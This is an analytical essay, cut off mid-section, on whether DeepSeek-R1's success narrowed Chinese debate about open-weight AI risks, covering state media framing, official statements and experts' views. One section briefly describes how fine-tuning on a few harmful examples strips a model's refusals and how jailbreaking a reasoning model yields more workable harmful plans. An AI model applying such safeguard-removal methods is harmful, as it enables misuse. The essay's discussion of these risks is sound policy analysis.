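# Did DeepSeek's Success Narrow the Chinese Debate over Open-Weight AI Risks?

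## DeepSeek-R1, open weights and how to tell whether a debate has narrowed

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that DeepSeek, a start-up in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, released on 20 January 2025. Anyone may download, run and alter it free of charge. The release shocked investors abroad, while officials and media in China treated it as a national achievement. Because the country's most admired model was now one that anyone could download, some Chinese scientists, lawyers and policy advisers may have become more reluctant to warn about the dangers of publishing powerful models. No study seems to have measured this directly, and testing it requires first deciding what would count as a narrower debate.

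### What DeepSeek released

R1 is a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made it. The team started from V3, a general model that DeepSeek had released the month before R1, and trained a first version, R1-Zero, by trial and error. The model produced sixteen answers to each question in mathematics, coding or logic. A fixed rule checked whether each final result was correct, and training then made the better-than-average answers more likely. Nobody showed the model how to reason, yet its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The team then produced R1 through further rounds of training, in which they worked on readability and added rewards for helpful and harmless replies.

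The surprise had much to do with chips. Since October 2022 the US government had restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training such models, and the EU's institute for security studies, EUISS, recalls that many people doubted a Chinese company could reach the frontier without them. R1 then performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks, and DeepSeek claimed to have achieved this at much lower cost. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suffered the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), which recounts these events, adds that close observers had been following the company for some time and that AI scientists already knew some of its methods.

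The best-known cost figure came eight months later, in September 2025, when DeepSeek disclosed in a *Nature* article that training on 512 Nvidia H800 chips had cost $294,000. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites this figure. R1 starts from V3, so the figure leaves out the cost of building V3.

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which permits almost any use, including commercial use and redistribution. V3's license had limited both. The company also published smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that imitate R1's reasoning and cost less to run.

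### Open weights, and why they worry people

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer can keep them on its own servers and sell access, or publish them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with more than 100 contributing experts, distinguishes seven levels of access, from models fully closed to outsiders to models whose weights, data and code are all freely available. R1 is at the fifth level, with Meta's Llama 4, because its weights can be downloaded but its full training data and code cannot. Strictly speaking, such models are open-weight, though people often call them "open source". An outsider can run R1 and change it but cannot rebuild it or inspect everything that went into it.

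For most warnings the missing data hardly matter, because the weights are enough to cause the trouble. Two facts do most of the work.

A company can release a closed model's weights whenever it likes, but nobody can recall them once they are published. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, which will stop casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it or pass it on. Restrictions on who may download a model do not help much either. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, cite Meta's first LLaMA model, of March 2023, to show how hard such restrictions are to enforce.

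Users can also remove the safeguards. A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, and further training, known as fine-tuning, can undo this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, collects evidence that a small number of harmful examples can be enough, and that an attacker can get the model to write them. Attackers don't all need this skill, because one competent team can strip the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else to download.

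A company that keeps its model closed has other defences, such as input and output filters and the power to ban an account. Releasing the weights does not give users' copies these defences. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek write that fine-tuning could compromise a public model's protections, and that a user who tricks R1 into discussing explosives may get a more workable plan because the model reasons better. They rate R1's own safety as moderate, similar to that of the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as much better when R1 is combined with a separate risk control system. Someone who runs R1 on a private server does not have to use that system.

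Those two facts do not mean that DeepSeek should have kept R1 to itself. Open weights let researchers examine a model, small firms build on it, and hospitals use it without sending patient data to anyone. More importantly, both facts concern control, and losing control matters only if it leads to harm that would not otherwise occur. This extra harm is usually called marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues define it as the misuse that an open model adds beyond what closed models and older tools, such as web search, already allow. They reviewed seven commonly cited kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and scams, and found that past studies mostly failed to measure marginal risk.

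The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also records the reply that each release may add only a little risk over the last, but these additions may sum to a lot. Whoever is right, a person can accept both facts about weights and still favour publication because they think the marginal risk is low. A Chinese expert who holds this view has a reason to say nothing about withholding models, even if nobody has pressured her.

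### Two Chinese words

Much of the relevant writing is in Chinese, and two of its key terms are broader than their English counterparts.

Kaiyuan (开源) literally means "open source". It is the usual word for releasing weights, but it also covers the older practice of sharing software code and, loosely, openness in general. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces the official phrase "open source and openness" to the government's 2017 AI development plan, which was written before R1 and today's large language models existed. When President Xi Jinping used the phrase in July 2026, it referred to open weights but kept its wider meaning and history. Official praise of kaiyuan therefore predates R1, and any rise in such praise after January 2025 started from well above zero.

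Anquan (安全) means both safety and security. A text that calls for the anquan of open-source (kaiyuan) models might be about terrorists and pathogens, or about bugs in shared code, leaks of personal data, or output that the censors would dislike. A count of every article containing both words would include many that have nothing to do with the irreversible release of a dangerous model, so a researcher has to read the articles to tell which ones warn about that risk.

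### Three claims in one

The idea that R1 narrowed the debate bundles together claims that need different evidence:

- (Celebration) Chinese officials, media and experts celebrated R1.
- (Bundling) They treated its openness as part of the achievement, so that criticism of open release came to sound like criticism of the achievement.
- (Narrowing) After that, caution about open models became rarer or weaker.

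Celebration is the easiest of the three claims to establish, but it proves little by itself, since a country can be proud of its aircraft industry and still ground an unsafe aircraft. Bundling gives people a motive to keep quiet, but only (Narrowing) is about what they did. It is easy to accept (Narrowing) just because the other two are plausible.

A researcher can look for narrowing by comparing the years before and after January 2025 on five questions, each of which can be answered at least partly from the record.

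- How many people warn about publishing weights, and what share are they of everyone who writes on open models?
- Who are they? Warnings from scientists with government posts carry a weight that warnings from students do not, and it matters whether the people who warned in 2024 still did so in 2026.
- What do they ask for?
- Where do they publish: in state newspapers, in law journals, in technical standards, or only in English for foreign readers?
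- Does speaking cost them anything, such as a post, a grant, a platform or their standing among colleagues?

The question about demands needs the most care because calls to withhold weights and calls for safeguards are very different. People who call for withholding think developers should not publish the weights of certain models, while people who call for safeguards accept publication if it comes with measures such as testing or liability rules. If only calls for safeguards remain, the debate has narrowed, even if people discuss the risks as much as before.

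Some documents call for both safeguards and withholding. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers release green models in full and yellow ones in stages or to vetted users. They suspend the release of red models, which have crossed a line on something like biological or cyber danger. Most of this is a call for safeguards, but the red zone is a conditional call to withhold, which a researcher would miss by filing the whole document under "safeguards". Commercial objections should not be counted, because an executive who argues that giving weights away loses money is not warning about harm.

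The hardest question to answer is whether people risked penalties for speaking out. Researchers may find traces of deleted articles but not of articles that people decided not to write, so a lack of recorded punishments is only weak evidence that people felt free to speak.

### What the answer could turn out to be

Showing that caution was suppressed would take evidence of pressure as well as a fall in the number of warnings. That evidence could be an editor's refusal, a withdrawn invitation, or testimony from people who say they held back. Without it, the people who fell silent may have changed their minds.

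People who urged caution may instead be raising their concerns in a standards committee or a journal that few outsiders read, or putting them more softly, asking for testing where they used to ask for a halt. To someone who reads only newspapers, this would look like suppression. Whether it is a loss depends on who the new audience is. A warning that moves from the newspapers to a ministry's drafting group may gain influence, but the public loses the chance to hear it.

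Another possibility is that caution did not shrink. About as many people, of similar standing, would still be making similar demands in similar venues, while others celebrated DeepSeek's success. The result could also differ by field, with lawyers voicing caution as before while company engineers go quiet.

We cannot decide between these by counting warnings, as an invented example shows. Suppose a researcher finds ten warnings about open models in the two years before R1 and ten in the two years after. Four of the earlier warnings include a call for developers to withhold weights, while none of the later ones do, and all of the later ones include calls for testing and clearer liability.

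The number of warnings stayed the same, at ten in each period, but the strongest position in the debate disappeared: all four calls to withhold weights came in the earlier period. If the twenty warnings were divided at random into two groups of ten, all four would fall in the earlier group about 4% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation if the warnings are independent of one another. They may well not be. If one professor wrote all four and then retired, for example, the apparent shift in Chinese opinion would reflect only that person's retirement.

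The totals can mislead in another way. Suppose the earlier warnings appeared among 100 articles on open models and the later ones among 1,000, because DeepSeek had attracted so much more coverage. The share of cautious articles would fall from 10% to 1%. Even though no one had stopped issuing warnings, a reader who picked an article at random would rarely find one.

### The missing comparison

Knowing how R1 changed the debate would require comparing the debate after January 2025 with the one China would have had in the same months without R1. Nobody can observe that second debate, so even a careful reading can only use the debate before the release as a stand-in.

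The number of warnings before R1 is an imperfect stand-in for the number there would have been without it, and the error can go in either direction. Suppose there were ten warnings before R1 and ten after. Models became much more capable over those years, which ought to alarm people, so without R1 there might have been twenty warnings. In that case R1 halved the number, even though the count stayed flat. Alternatively, interest in the subject might have been fading, and without R1 there would have been five. Then R1 doubled the number, perhaps by giving people something concrete to worry about.

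R1's release is also not a sharp dividing line. Officials had already supported kaiyuan for years, and according to Meinhardt and colleagues, DeepSeek received its first major political recognition after its December model, V3, drew attention.

The same paper describes how US policy thinking also warmed to open models after R1. Policymakers in Washington had been debating the risks of these models, but in July 2025 the White House published a plan that treated them as a strategic asset, and a month later OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019. The paper notes that some of these shifts were already under way before R1. If Chinese experts grew more relaxed during 2025, national pride in DeepSeek cannot be the whole explanation, because US policy thinking moved in the same direction. But the United States is not a clean control group, because R1 affected it too, as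 a competitor to beat.

One could follow named individuals to see whether their own views changed after DeepSeek-R1's release. One could also look at what the same Chinese outlets published on dangers unrelated to open release, such as deepfakes. If warnings about open weights declined while those other warnings continued, that would considerably strengthen the suspicion that something about openness had become awkward to discuss. If both declined, the cause was probably a general change of mood about AI.

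If hardly anyone in China was asking developers to withhold weights in 2023 and 2024, the absence of such demands in 2025 is not evidence that the debate narrowed or that R1 silenced anyone. Webster makes a similar point about foreign observers who keep asking why Beijing has not banned open-weight releases. They assume there was reason to expect a ban.

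## How officials and state media presented R1 and open source

Within a month of R1's release, DeepSeek's founder had attended meetings with Premier Li Qiang and with President Xi Jinping. The official accounts of those meetings do not mention open source. State media praised openness, and in March 2025 the spokesman for China's parliament did too.

Praise for the company alone would not support (Bundling), the claim that Chinese officials and media treated R1's openness as part of the achievement.

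### Two meetings in Beijing

On 20 January 2025, the day of R1's release, Li Qiang asked nine people for comments on a draft of the government's annual work report. They included two bankers, a world champion gymnast, a deputy director of the national library and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, the only one from a company that makes large language models. The state broadcaster CCTV, in a news item translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, reported that Li wanted technology and innovation to drive growth, but reported no comments from him about AI.

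Xinhua, the state news agency, did not name any of the speakers in *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025). The Hangzhou government named Liang in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng joins premier's roundtable* (2025) and called DeepSeek, a local company, a rising star. On 27 January CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's international channel, ran a profile of Liang and his "mysterious force from the East".

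R1 almost certainly did not earn Liang his invitation. According to Geopolitechs, DeepSeek released the model around noon and he then left for the meeting, so he must have been chosen earlier. DeepSeek therefore had official favour before R1 was widely known, probably because of V3, which fits the account by Meinhardt and colleagues of when political recognition began.

R1 was already widely known when Xi met private entrepreneurs on 17 February. Xinhua's official account, *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), named six executives who spoke, including Huawei's Ren Zhengfei and Xiaomi's Lei Jun, but not DeepSeek's Liang. Xi talked about fair access to markets and finance, and asked entrepreneurs to be patriotic. Xinhua quoted nothing from him on AI or open source.

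Video footage shows that Liang attended the meeting with Xi. CGTN (2025) identified him in the state broadcaster's footage as the man behind "the latest rising AI star", and Fortune (2025) also relied on video. The Standard's *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi* cites a Weibo post that named him, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account that belongs to CCTV's parent group.

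An official watching that footage would have learned that DeepSeek was in favour with the leadership, but not whether the leadership supported releasing model weights.

### A matter of national fortune

Feng Ji, the game developer who created the worldwide hit *Black Myth: Wukong*, called DeepSeek's work a "national destiny-level technological achievement", and the phrase caught on. The quotation here is taken from Afra's essay *DeepSeek and Destiny*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk. The Chinese word is guoyun (国运), the fate or fortune of the nation, which once linked the rise and fall of dynasties to the movements of the heavens. Xi had used it in 2018, when he told the country's top scientists that reform concerned national destiny.

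Chinese headline writers took up Feng's phrase and asked whether DeepSeek was a breakthrough of national destiny. Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the security company Qihoo 360, described DeepSeek as part of China's "AI Avengers Team" against American dominance. As Afra reports it, Zhou's remark was about the technology and China's standing. Feng also praised openness in his Weibo post, where he listed open source among DeepSeek's breakthroughs and said that anyone could download and deploy the model.

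Openness also came up in a forged text attributed to Liang, which people shared on the eve of the Lunar New Year as his modest reply to the talk of national destiny. The text said that by going open source, DeepSeek had merely added a few screws to a structure that others had built. Many people thought it was genuine, but Liang had kept silent.

Business Recorder described Liang as the face of China's tech industry and its hope of overcoming American export controls. In an interview with Liberation Daily, the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo predicted that people would remember 2025 as a landmark year for Chinese science. On 19 December 2025, the organisers of an annual language event in Beijing named DeepSeek China's word of the year. Xinmin Weekly (2026) quoted people in the industry who thought that the model's influence on China's destiny was still underrated.

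People clearly celebrated, but it is less clear how far the celebration spread beyond those who follow technology. A columnist in Caixin (2025), a Chinese business publication, reported that Baidu searches for DeepSeek during the Spring Festival holiday far exceeded searches for holiday films or the travel rush. The columnist took this as a sign that the model was popular with ordinary people and called DeepSeek a boost to national confidence. But people also search for things they only want to try. Afra relied on personal observation of social media, without a sample or a count, and one reader living in China commented under the essay that they had seen very little extra optimism.

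### Openness becomes the lesson

Through February, writers in the state press began to explain why DeepSeek had succeeded, and many of them settled on its openness.

Xinhua (2025) made the argument most fully, in an article of 21 February. It said the greatest lesson of DeepSeek's success was that "open source models are surpassing proprietary ones", and cited Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, in support. Xinhua also asked R1 to explain its success, and the answer listed "building an open ecosystem" among the reasons, though a chatbot's explanation of its own success is weak evidence. The article called R1 "fully open-source", although DeepSeek had not published its full training data and code. It tied the release to state policy by presenting it as consistent with the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal of October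 2023.

The only public worry about AI in Xinhua's article was about jobs. A would-be illustrator doubted that he could compete with machine-made art, and another user of the same platform advised him to learn the tools and join in. No one in the article raised concerns about misuse of the model's weights.

Other articles made similar points. In *Open Source Propels Global AI Innovation*, an opinion piece in Science and Technology Daily, Yu (2025) wrote that DeepSeek showed both China's leading role in spreading AI and "a vision of openness and collaboration". In *How China Propels Global AI Innovation* (Yao, 2025), an interview in the Overseas Edition of People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, a Fudan University scholar credited local talent and open-source strategies with breaking a monopoly of computing power. This was an academic's opinion rather than an editorial, though the newspaper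 chose to print it. *DeepSeek inspires the 'deep seek' for humanity* (Li, 2025) appeared in a CGTN series whose editors credited the open-source model with lowering costs and making it easier to enter AI development. China Daily's *Rise of DeepSeek sheds light on Chinese AI path* (2025) praised "open innovation" as a way to avoid the inefficiency of working behind closed doors.

A columnist in China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, quoted an economist who thought DeepSeek showed open models overtaking closed ones, and then, oddly, saw the same open ethos in China's decision to let more foreigners in without a visa. Openness in this sense has little to do with model weights and stands for a country at ease with the world, so anyone who objects to publishing weights risks sounding opposed to that too.

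Writers on Huanqiu, the website of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, went further and credited the state for China's open-source models. They described leading models, including one that MiniMax released a few days before R1, as products of a Chinese open-source approach to development, and they attributed the strength of that approach to the government's 2017 AI plan and 2021 five-year plan. By 1 April, *开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个"首次"* (2025), a briefing on the server of China's Ministry of Commerce, had recommended that China make full use of the open-source trend to spread AI more widely and equally.

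Editors did allow technical reservations, as in the headline of China Daily's *DeepSeek a breakthrough but bottlenecks remain* (2025), published on 21 February.

The clearest official statement came on 4 March, when Lou Qinjian, spokesman for that year's session of the National People's Congress, China's parliament, answered a question about DeepSeek at a press conference. Fan (2025) reported his answer for China Daily in *DeepSeek's success proves China's innovative, open, sharing approach*. Lou praised the company as one of a rising group, and its young staff as the backbone of Chinese science. He said the open-source path had helped AI spread around the world and contributed "China's wisdom", and that the breakthroughs showed an innovative, open and sharing approach was the right choice.

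This is the best evidence a critic of open weights could cite for (Bundling). At one of the most prominent political events of the year, Lou treated DeepSeek's success as proof that openness was right, as the claim requires.

But in the same answer he conceded that AI brings unknown risks and new tasks in security, social governance and ethics, and said that China opposed stretching the concept of national security too far. CGTN's *NPC spokesperson explains how China ensures data privacy, security* (2025) reports that he had been asked about DeepSeek's popularity together with concerns about the use of AI. His concession leaves a Chinese scientist free to talk about risk in general. His remark about national security could make one kind of warning awkward, because a domestic expert who called DeepSeek's openness a security problem might sound like the foreigners Lou was rebuking. This is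 an inference about how listeners might have taken him. Lou himself criticised people who politicise technology, but nobody in China.

### How much of this was new?

Two things about this coverage should make us cautious.

Much of this coverage appeared in English, in outlets that exist largely to address foreigners, and praising openness is good diplomacy. A professor in Beijing deciding whether to publish a warning about open-weight AI would be influenced more by CCTV's domestic news or the newspapers her colleagues read, so Lou's remarks and the Huanqiu article are stronger evidence here than an English column on visas.

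Officials also supported open source before R1. The 2023 initiative that Xinhua cited had already called for AI technologies to be publicly available on open-source terms, and "open source" had appeared in government plans for years. R1 gave officials a success to associate with the idea. After January 2025, a Chinese critic of open release would have been disagreeing with the popular explanation for that success as well as with government policy.

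Policy documents show what the government endorsed, not how often or how warmly newspapers repeated it, so they cannot settle whether state journalists wrote about open models differently in 2023 and 2024 than in 2025. A proper comparison would take articles from 2023 and 2024 on models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and articles from the same outlets on DeepSeek in 2025. Readers would then mark each one for praise of openness and for mention of misuse. The Baidu searches and Afra's observations do not measure how far the tone of coverage, or of Weibo posts, changed.

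The coverage also cannot show whether propaganda officials told editors to praise openness or leave out its dangers. State media would be unlikely to print such an instruction, and Afra's essay mentions none. Uniform praise is poor evidence that one existed, because editors who had seen Liang in the room with Xi could work out what coverage would be welcome.

### Warnings in the same weeks

While the press celebrated, the leadership issued several warnings about AI, some of them quite strong.

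The first came on 21 January, one day after R1's release. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and one of the Party's seven top leaders, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked global competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a highly probable but neglected danger. He compared safety to the brakes of a car, without which a driver cannot accelerate with confidence. *AI Safety in China #19*, a digest of these months by the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, notes that top officials rarely apply the term to specific risks. They had used it before about finance, usually alongside concrete government action.

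On 25 February the government released a revised National Emergency Response Plan, replacing the 2005 version. It listed AI safety among the risks that authorities should monitor, along with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, held a study session on building a safer China. Xi treated AI safety there as part of national security, and the session classed AI risks as a public security matter, along with disasters, workplace accidents and unsafe food and drugs. It favoured prevention over response.

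In Concordia AI's summary, none of the three concerned open weights. Ding was worried about countries racing one another. He called for a central role for the United Nations and wide access to AI's benefits, so that the technology would not become a "game for the rich". Lou used nearly the same image in his March answer praising open source. Someone who shares Ding's fear of a race could easily see free Chinese models as part of the solution.

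The Politburo's preference for prevention applies to open weights, perhaps more than anyone at the session intended. Developers cannot recall published weights, so a government that wants to prevent harm from them has to act before release. A critic could have used that principle to argue for withholding weights, but Concordia AI does not report anyone doing so there.

Concordia AI traces the emergency plan and the study session to a July 2024 decision of the Party's Central Committee, which linked AI safety to national security. Both were on their way before R1 existed, so these warnings were not a reaction to it. They don't prove that R1 made no difference, but they do show that the leadership saw no need to tone down its general warnings in the weeks when praise for DeepSeek was loudest.

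State media also carried such warnings. In February they covered at length the launch of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. During the parliamentary session in March, China Daily (2025) reported calls for better regulation of AI misuse. The session's main documents were milder. The premier's work report added a reference to large models but did not mention AI safety, and parliament's standing committee promised only more research on AI legislation. The state planning commission, however, mentioned building safety and ethics into AI development for the first time. Concordia AI saw much the same dual message on development and safety as the year before, and attributed the extra emphasis on development partly to DeepSeek.

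When these officials called for AI safety, or anquan, they may also have meant chiefly the control of political content. Alex Colville of the China Media Project examined the standards for generative AI that the internet regulator released in March 2025. The standards require developers to test a model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and to guard against 31 main risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are at the top of the list. When Colville used a third-party provider to ask a later version of R1 about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, the model gave a stock answer about the government's good work. Political controls of this kind therefore remain at least partly in place after a model is downloaded.

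There is thus no example from early 2025 of a senior official warning about open weights. This absence would support (Narrowing) only if officials had given such warnings before R1, and the 2023 initiative suggests they had not.

### Xi's speech of July 2026

Eighteen months later, on 16 July 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that soon led a ranking for front-end coding. The next day, Chinese leader Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that he urged his audience to seize a rare and historic opportunity to encourage open source. In the same speech, he warned that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

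According to Webster's analysis, published a month later, Xi offered four "views" on international AI development. The first was about openness and shared benefit, and the second was about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable. Near the end, Xi called for better measures to guard against loss of control, which Webster takes to include AI systems going rogue as well as other things a Party leader might want to control.

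Some observers ignored much of the speech when they interpreted it as an endorsement of open weights regardless of the risks. They could cite a plain sentence from it in support, and Chinese companies did continue to publish model weights.

Webster rejects that reading. He thinks the speech repeats a formula Xi used in 2014, in which development is the foundation of security and security is the precondition of development. On his account, the government embraces open models, puts equal weight on control, and has not decided how to balance the two. This interpretation accounts for the whole speech, but it predicts little. A leader can endorse both goals without saying which he would give up, and officials could cite the same formula to support a ban or another decade of free releases.

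Analysts at CNAS, a Washington think tank, are more pessimistic. They expect the two priorities to become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier, because each release may spread powerful capabilities beyond Beijing's control. They cite reports that the commerce ministry had already asked leading companies about restricting foreign access.

Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, doubt that there is much of a contradiction. Beijing's idea of security includes not depending on foreign suppliers. A ministry, bank or army unit that holds a model's weights can run it offline on classified data, and no foreign company can cut it off. On this view, Xi's calls for security are partly calls for open models.

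Sovereignty explains why Beijing wants Chinese models whose weights it can hold, but not why it lets the whole world download them. The army needs the weights, but the government could get them from a Chinese company without a public release. Allowing public release must have other reasons, such as influence abroad or help from outside developers, both of which Cheung and Wang discuss. A sufficiently frightening risk could outweigh those benefits.

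The readings differ less on this question than they appear to. All but the first are compatible with the state holding some models back, and none of the analysts reports Xi saying that a model may become uncontrollable because its weights are public. In the passages they quote, he praised open source and warned of loss of control, but did not connect the two.

Cheung and Wang report that by late July the state media account Yuyuan Tantian was explaining the reasoning for tiered controls to the general public. The same account had confirmed Liang's presence at Xi's meeting in February 2025. As they describe the controls, companies would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones for use inside China. The report they cite is dated 27 July, the day Moonshot publicly released Kimi K3's full weights.

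Cheung and Wang summarize the account's explanation in one sentence without quoting it, and they stress that tiered controls have not become law. A commentary account can also suggest an idea that officials later drop. Still, a model can't be confined to China if its weights are posted on Hugging Face, so the top tier amounts to a call to withhold the weights of any model placed in it. If Cheung and Wang have described the explanation correctly, an outlet of the state broadcaster presented that position to a mass audience ten days after Xi had praised open source.

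## What scientists and policy advisers said before and after R1

In March 2024, ten months before R1, three prominent figures in Chinese AI discussed on a panel in Beijing whether open or closed models are safer for humanity. None of them proposed keeping any model's weights private, even though all three had helped draft a statement on red lines for AI that same month. They drafted it at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

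How far (Narrowing) can be true depends on how much caution there was before R1.

### The Beijing panel

Bit Wise (2024), an anonymous writer on Chinese AI policy, translated the discussion for ChinaTalk in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* The moderator, evolutionary biologist Zhou Zhonghe, repeatedly raised safety, but his guests usually turned to other topics.

Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet and directs Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, said open source "should be encouraged". He compared current AI research to basic science, where researchers usually publish their findings. Companies could then compete on products. He thought this pattern of open research and closed products had served human progress well.

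When Zhou asked about safety, Xue replied that people who intend evil will find a way whether models are open or closed. He thought it was more important to have a regulatory system that stops them from abusing the technology.

As it stands, this reply is weak. Determined people will certainly try to misuse AI, but the risk depends on how many succeed, and how much harm they do, once they have a capable model whose safeguards they can remove. Xue's own example was biotechnology, which can also be misused, and there governments restrict access to dangerous pathogens as well as punishing abuse. His reply works only if open models add little marginal risk. He may well have believed that, and in March 2024 it was reasonable to, but he did not argue for it.

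Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, a leading research institute, was more cautious. He agreed that openness helps a young field and added that open models are easier to verify and review. But he wanted every future AI model to pass a safety certification. At a closed-door meeting, he had heard that 95% of research spending on nuclear power equipment goes to safety. He asked why the AI field should not spend 10% or 15% on safety, given that AI might lead to human extinction.

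Zhang's proposal is a call for safeguards. It also comes close to a call to withhold models that fail certification, because the test would be pointless if no model could fail it, and a model that failed would presumably stay unpublished. But Zhang wanted closed models to pass the same test, and he gave no sign of expecting open ones to fail it more often.

The third guest, ByteDance's head of research, treated openness as a matter of business strategy. Of the other two guests, one supported openness and the other called for safeguards.

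### Nineteen anonymous interviews

People may be careful about what they say on stage, but between March and June 2024, researchers from a Washington think tank put similar questions to Chinese experts in private. *How Experts in China and the United Kingdom View AI Risks* (Xu and Castro, 2024) reports on interviews of about an hour each with 24 people, 19 from China and 5 from the United Kingdom. The interviewees worked at universities, research institutes, technology companies and consultancies. Xu and Castro chose them for their expertise, let them decline to be recorded and kept them anonymous.

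Xu and Castro first asked what worried each person most about AI safety, and counted only the initial answer. Seventeen of the 24 people named risks from unsafe systems, such as models that fail under unexpected conditions. Four named harms to society, and three named existential threats. Xu and Castro associate the existential worries with some of the Chinese experts, so at most three of the nineteen Chinese experts gave that answer.

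All 24 interviewees agreed that open models bring significant benefits. Their main worry about these models was malicious use, followed by violations of privacy. But they also agreed that people with bad intentions can attack or abuse any model. One Chinese interviewee said that for an attacker with the necessary knowledge and technology, "whether the model is open or closed does not matter".

The interviewee's claim applies only to skilled attackers, who may indeed manage whether or not a model's weights are released. Calls to withhold weights, however, are mostly about unskilled attackers, who can download a model that someone else has already stripped of its safeguards.

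Several interviewees called for safeguards. One Chinese expert thought developers should face consequences if they released products without following safety protocols. Another wanted legislators to build a framework for evaluating a model's strength at each stage of development, to keep the technology under control. Some worried that open-source AI had no common standards. Xu and Castro report no calls to withhold model weights, and one Chinese expert praised a draft law for offering open-source developers money and tax relief.

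The interviews were anonymous, which makes them more useful evidence than the panel because interviewees had less reason to please an audience. But only nineteen people were interviewed. If one in ten Chinese experts had favoured withholding some weights, a random sample of nineteen would have missed all of them about one time in seven. The sample was also not random, and Xu and Castro were looking for common ground on which the two countries could cooperate. The interviews make it unlikely that calls to withhold weights were common in China in 2024, but some experts may still have held that view.

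On 10 and 11 December 2024, about six weeks before R1, Peking University's Institute for AI hosted a workshop on the risks of open-source AI. According to *Statement on Enhancing International Collaboration on Open-Source AI Safety* (Castro, 2024), the participants worked on a joint statement. The text, which the Center for Data Innovation (2024) published, also calls for safeguards. It urges researchers to concentrate on the additional risks that come with wide access to open-source AI and to ensure that these are mitigated "to prevent widespread harm". The workshop ran under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids identifying participants, so we cannot tell how many of them were Chinese.

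### Fear of AI without fear of open weights

Some Chinese scientists were much more alarmed than this suggests. At the World AI Conference (WAIC) in July 2024, Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans. He warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", either by the nature of the machines or because of malicious people. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) quote him at length in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.

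Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who heads an AI research institute at Tsinghua, said in May 2023 that nations should put safety and responsibility above all technical and industrial advances (CGTN, *AI safety and responsibility above all else*, 2023). Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had warned the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. In September 2024 he told a seminar in Beijing that countries govern AI because they face risks they cannot fully anticipate, not to compete for influence (China Daily, *AI risk prevention and safety governance are not about countries competing*, 2024). Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* lists Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the scientists most vocal on safety.

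None of the remarks above is about publishing weights, and someone can fear AI without opposing open release. A person who shares Yao's fears would call for withholding weights only if they also believed that the marginal risk of open weights is high and that it outweighs what they contribute to research, competition and oversight. Xue and most of Xu and Castro's interviewees seem to have doubted the first point, and Zhang Hongjiang's remark about verification is relevant to the second. The WAIC quotation doesn't show whether Yao accepted either. I would therefore classify his view, Zhang Ya-Qin's and Zeng's as general caution, which is neither support for open models nor opposition to them.

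### How much caution was there to lose?

No one in these records from 2023 and 2024 called for withholding model weights. Calls for safeguards came from Zhang Hongjiang, several interviewees and the December workshop. Xue gave the most explicit support for openness, and everyone Xu and Castro interviewed saw large benefits in it.

So there is very little evidence for the strongest version of (Narrowing), that R1 drove calls to withhold model weights out of the Chinese debate. A weaker version remains possible, in which R1 discouraged people from asking for tests and standards, or from raising the subject at all.

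DeepSeek's success could also have prevented new warnings. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, recalls that Chinese decision makers treated the safety of large general models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged behind American ones. If experts reasoned the same way, they had little reason to give warnings in 2024, because releasing a weak model adds little danger. That reason weakened as Chinese models caught up, so if experts still gave almost no warnings after January 2025, that would need another explanation.

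### A safety association, three weeks after R1

In February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Xue introduced it as the counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, and Yao gave a keynote on the growth of technical safety teams in China. Concordia AI lists eight founding members, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry.

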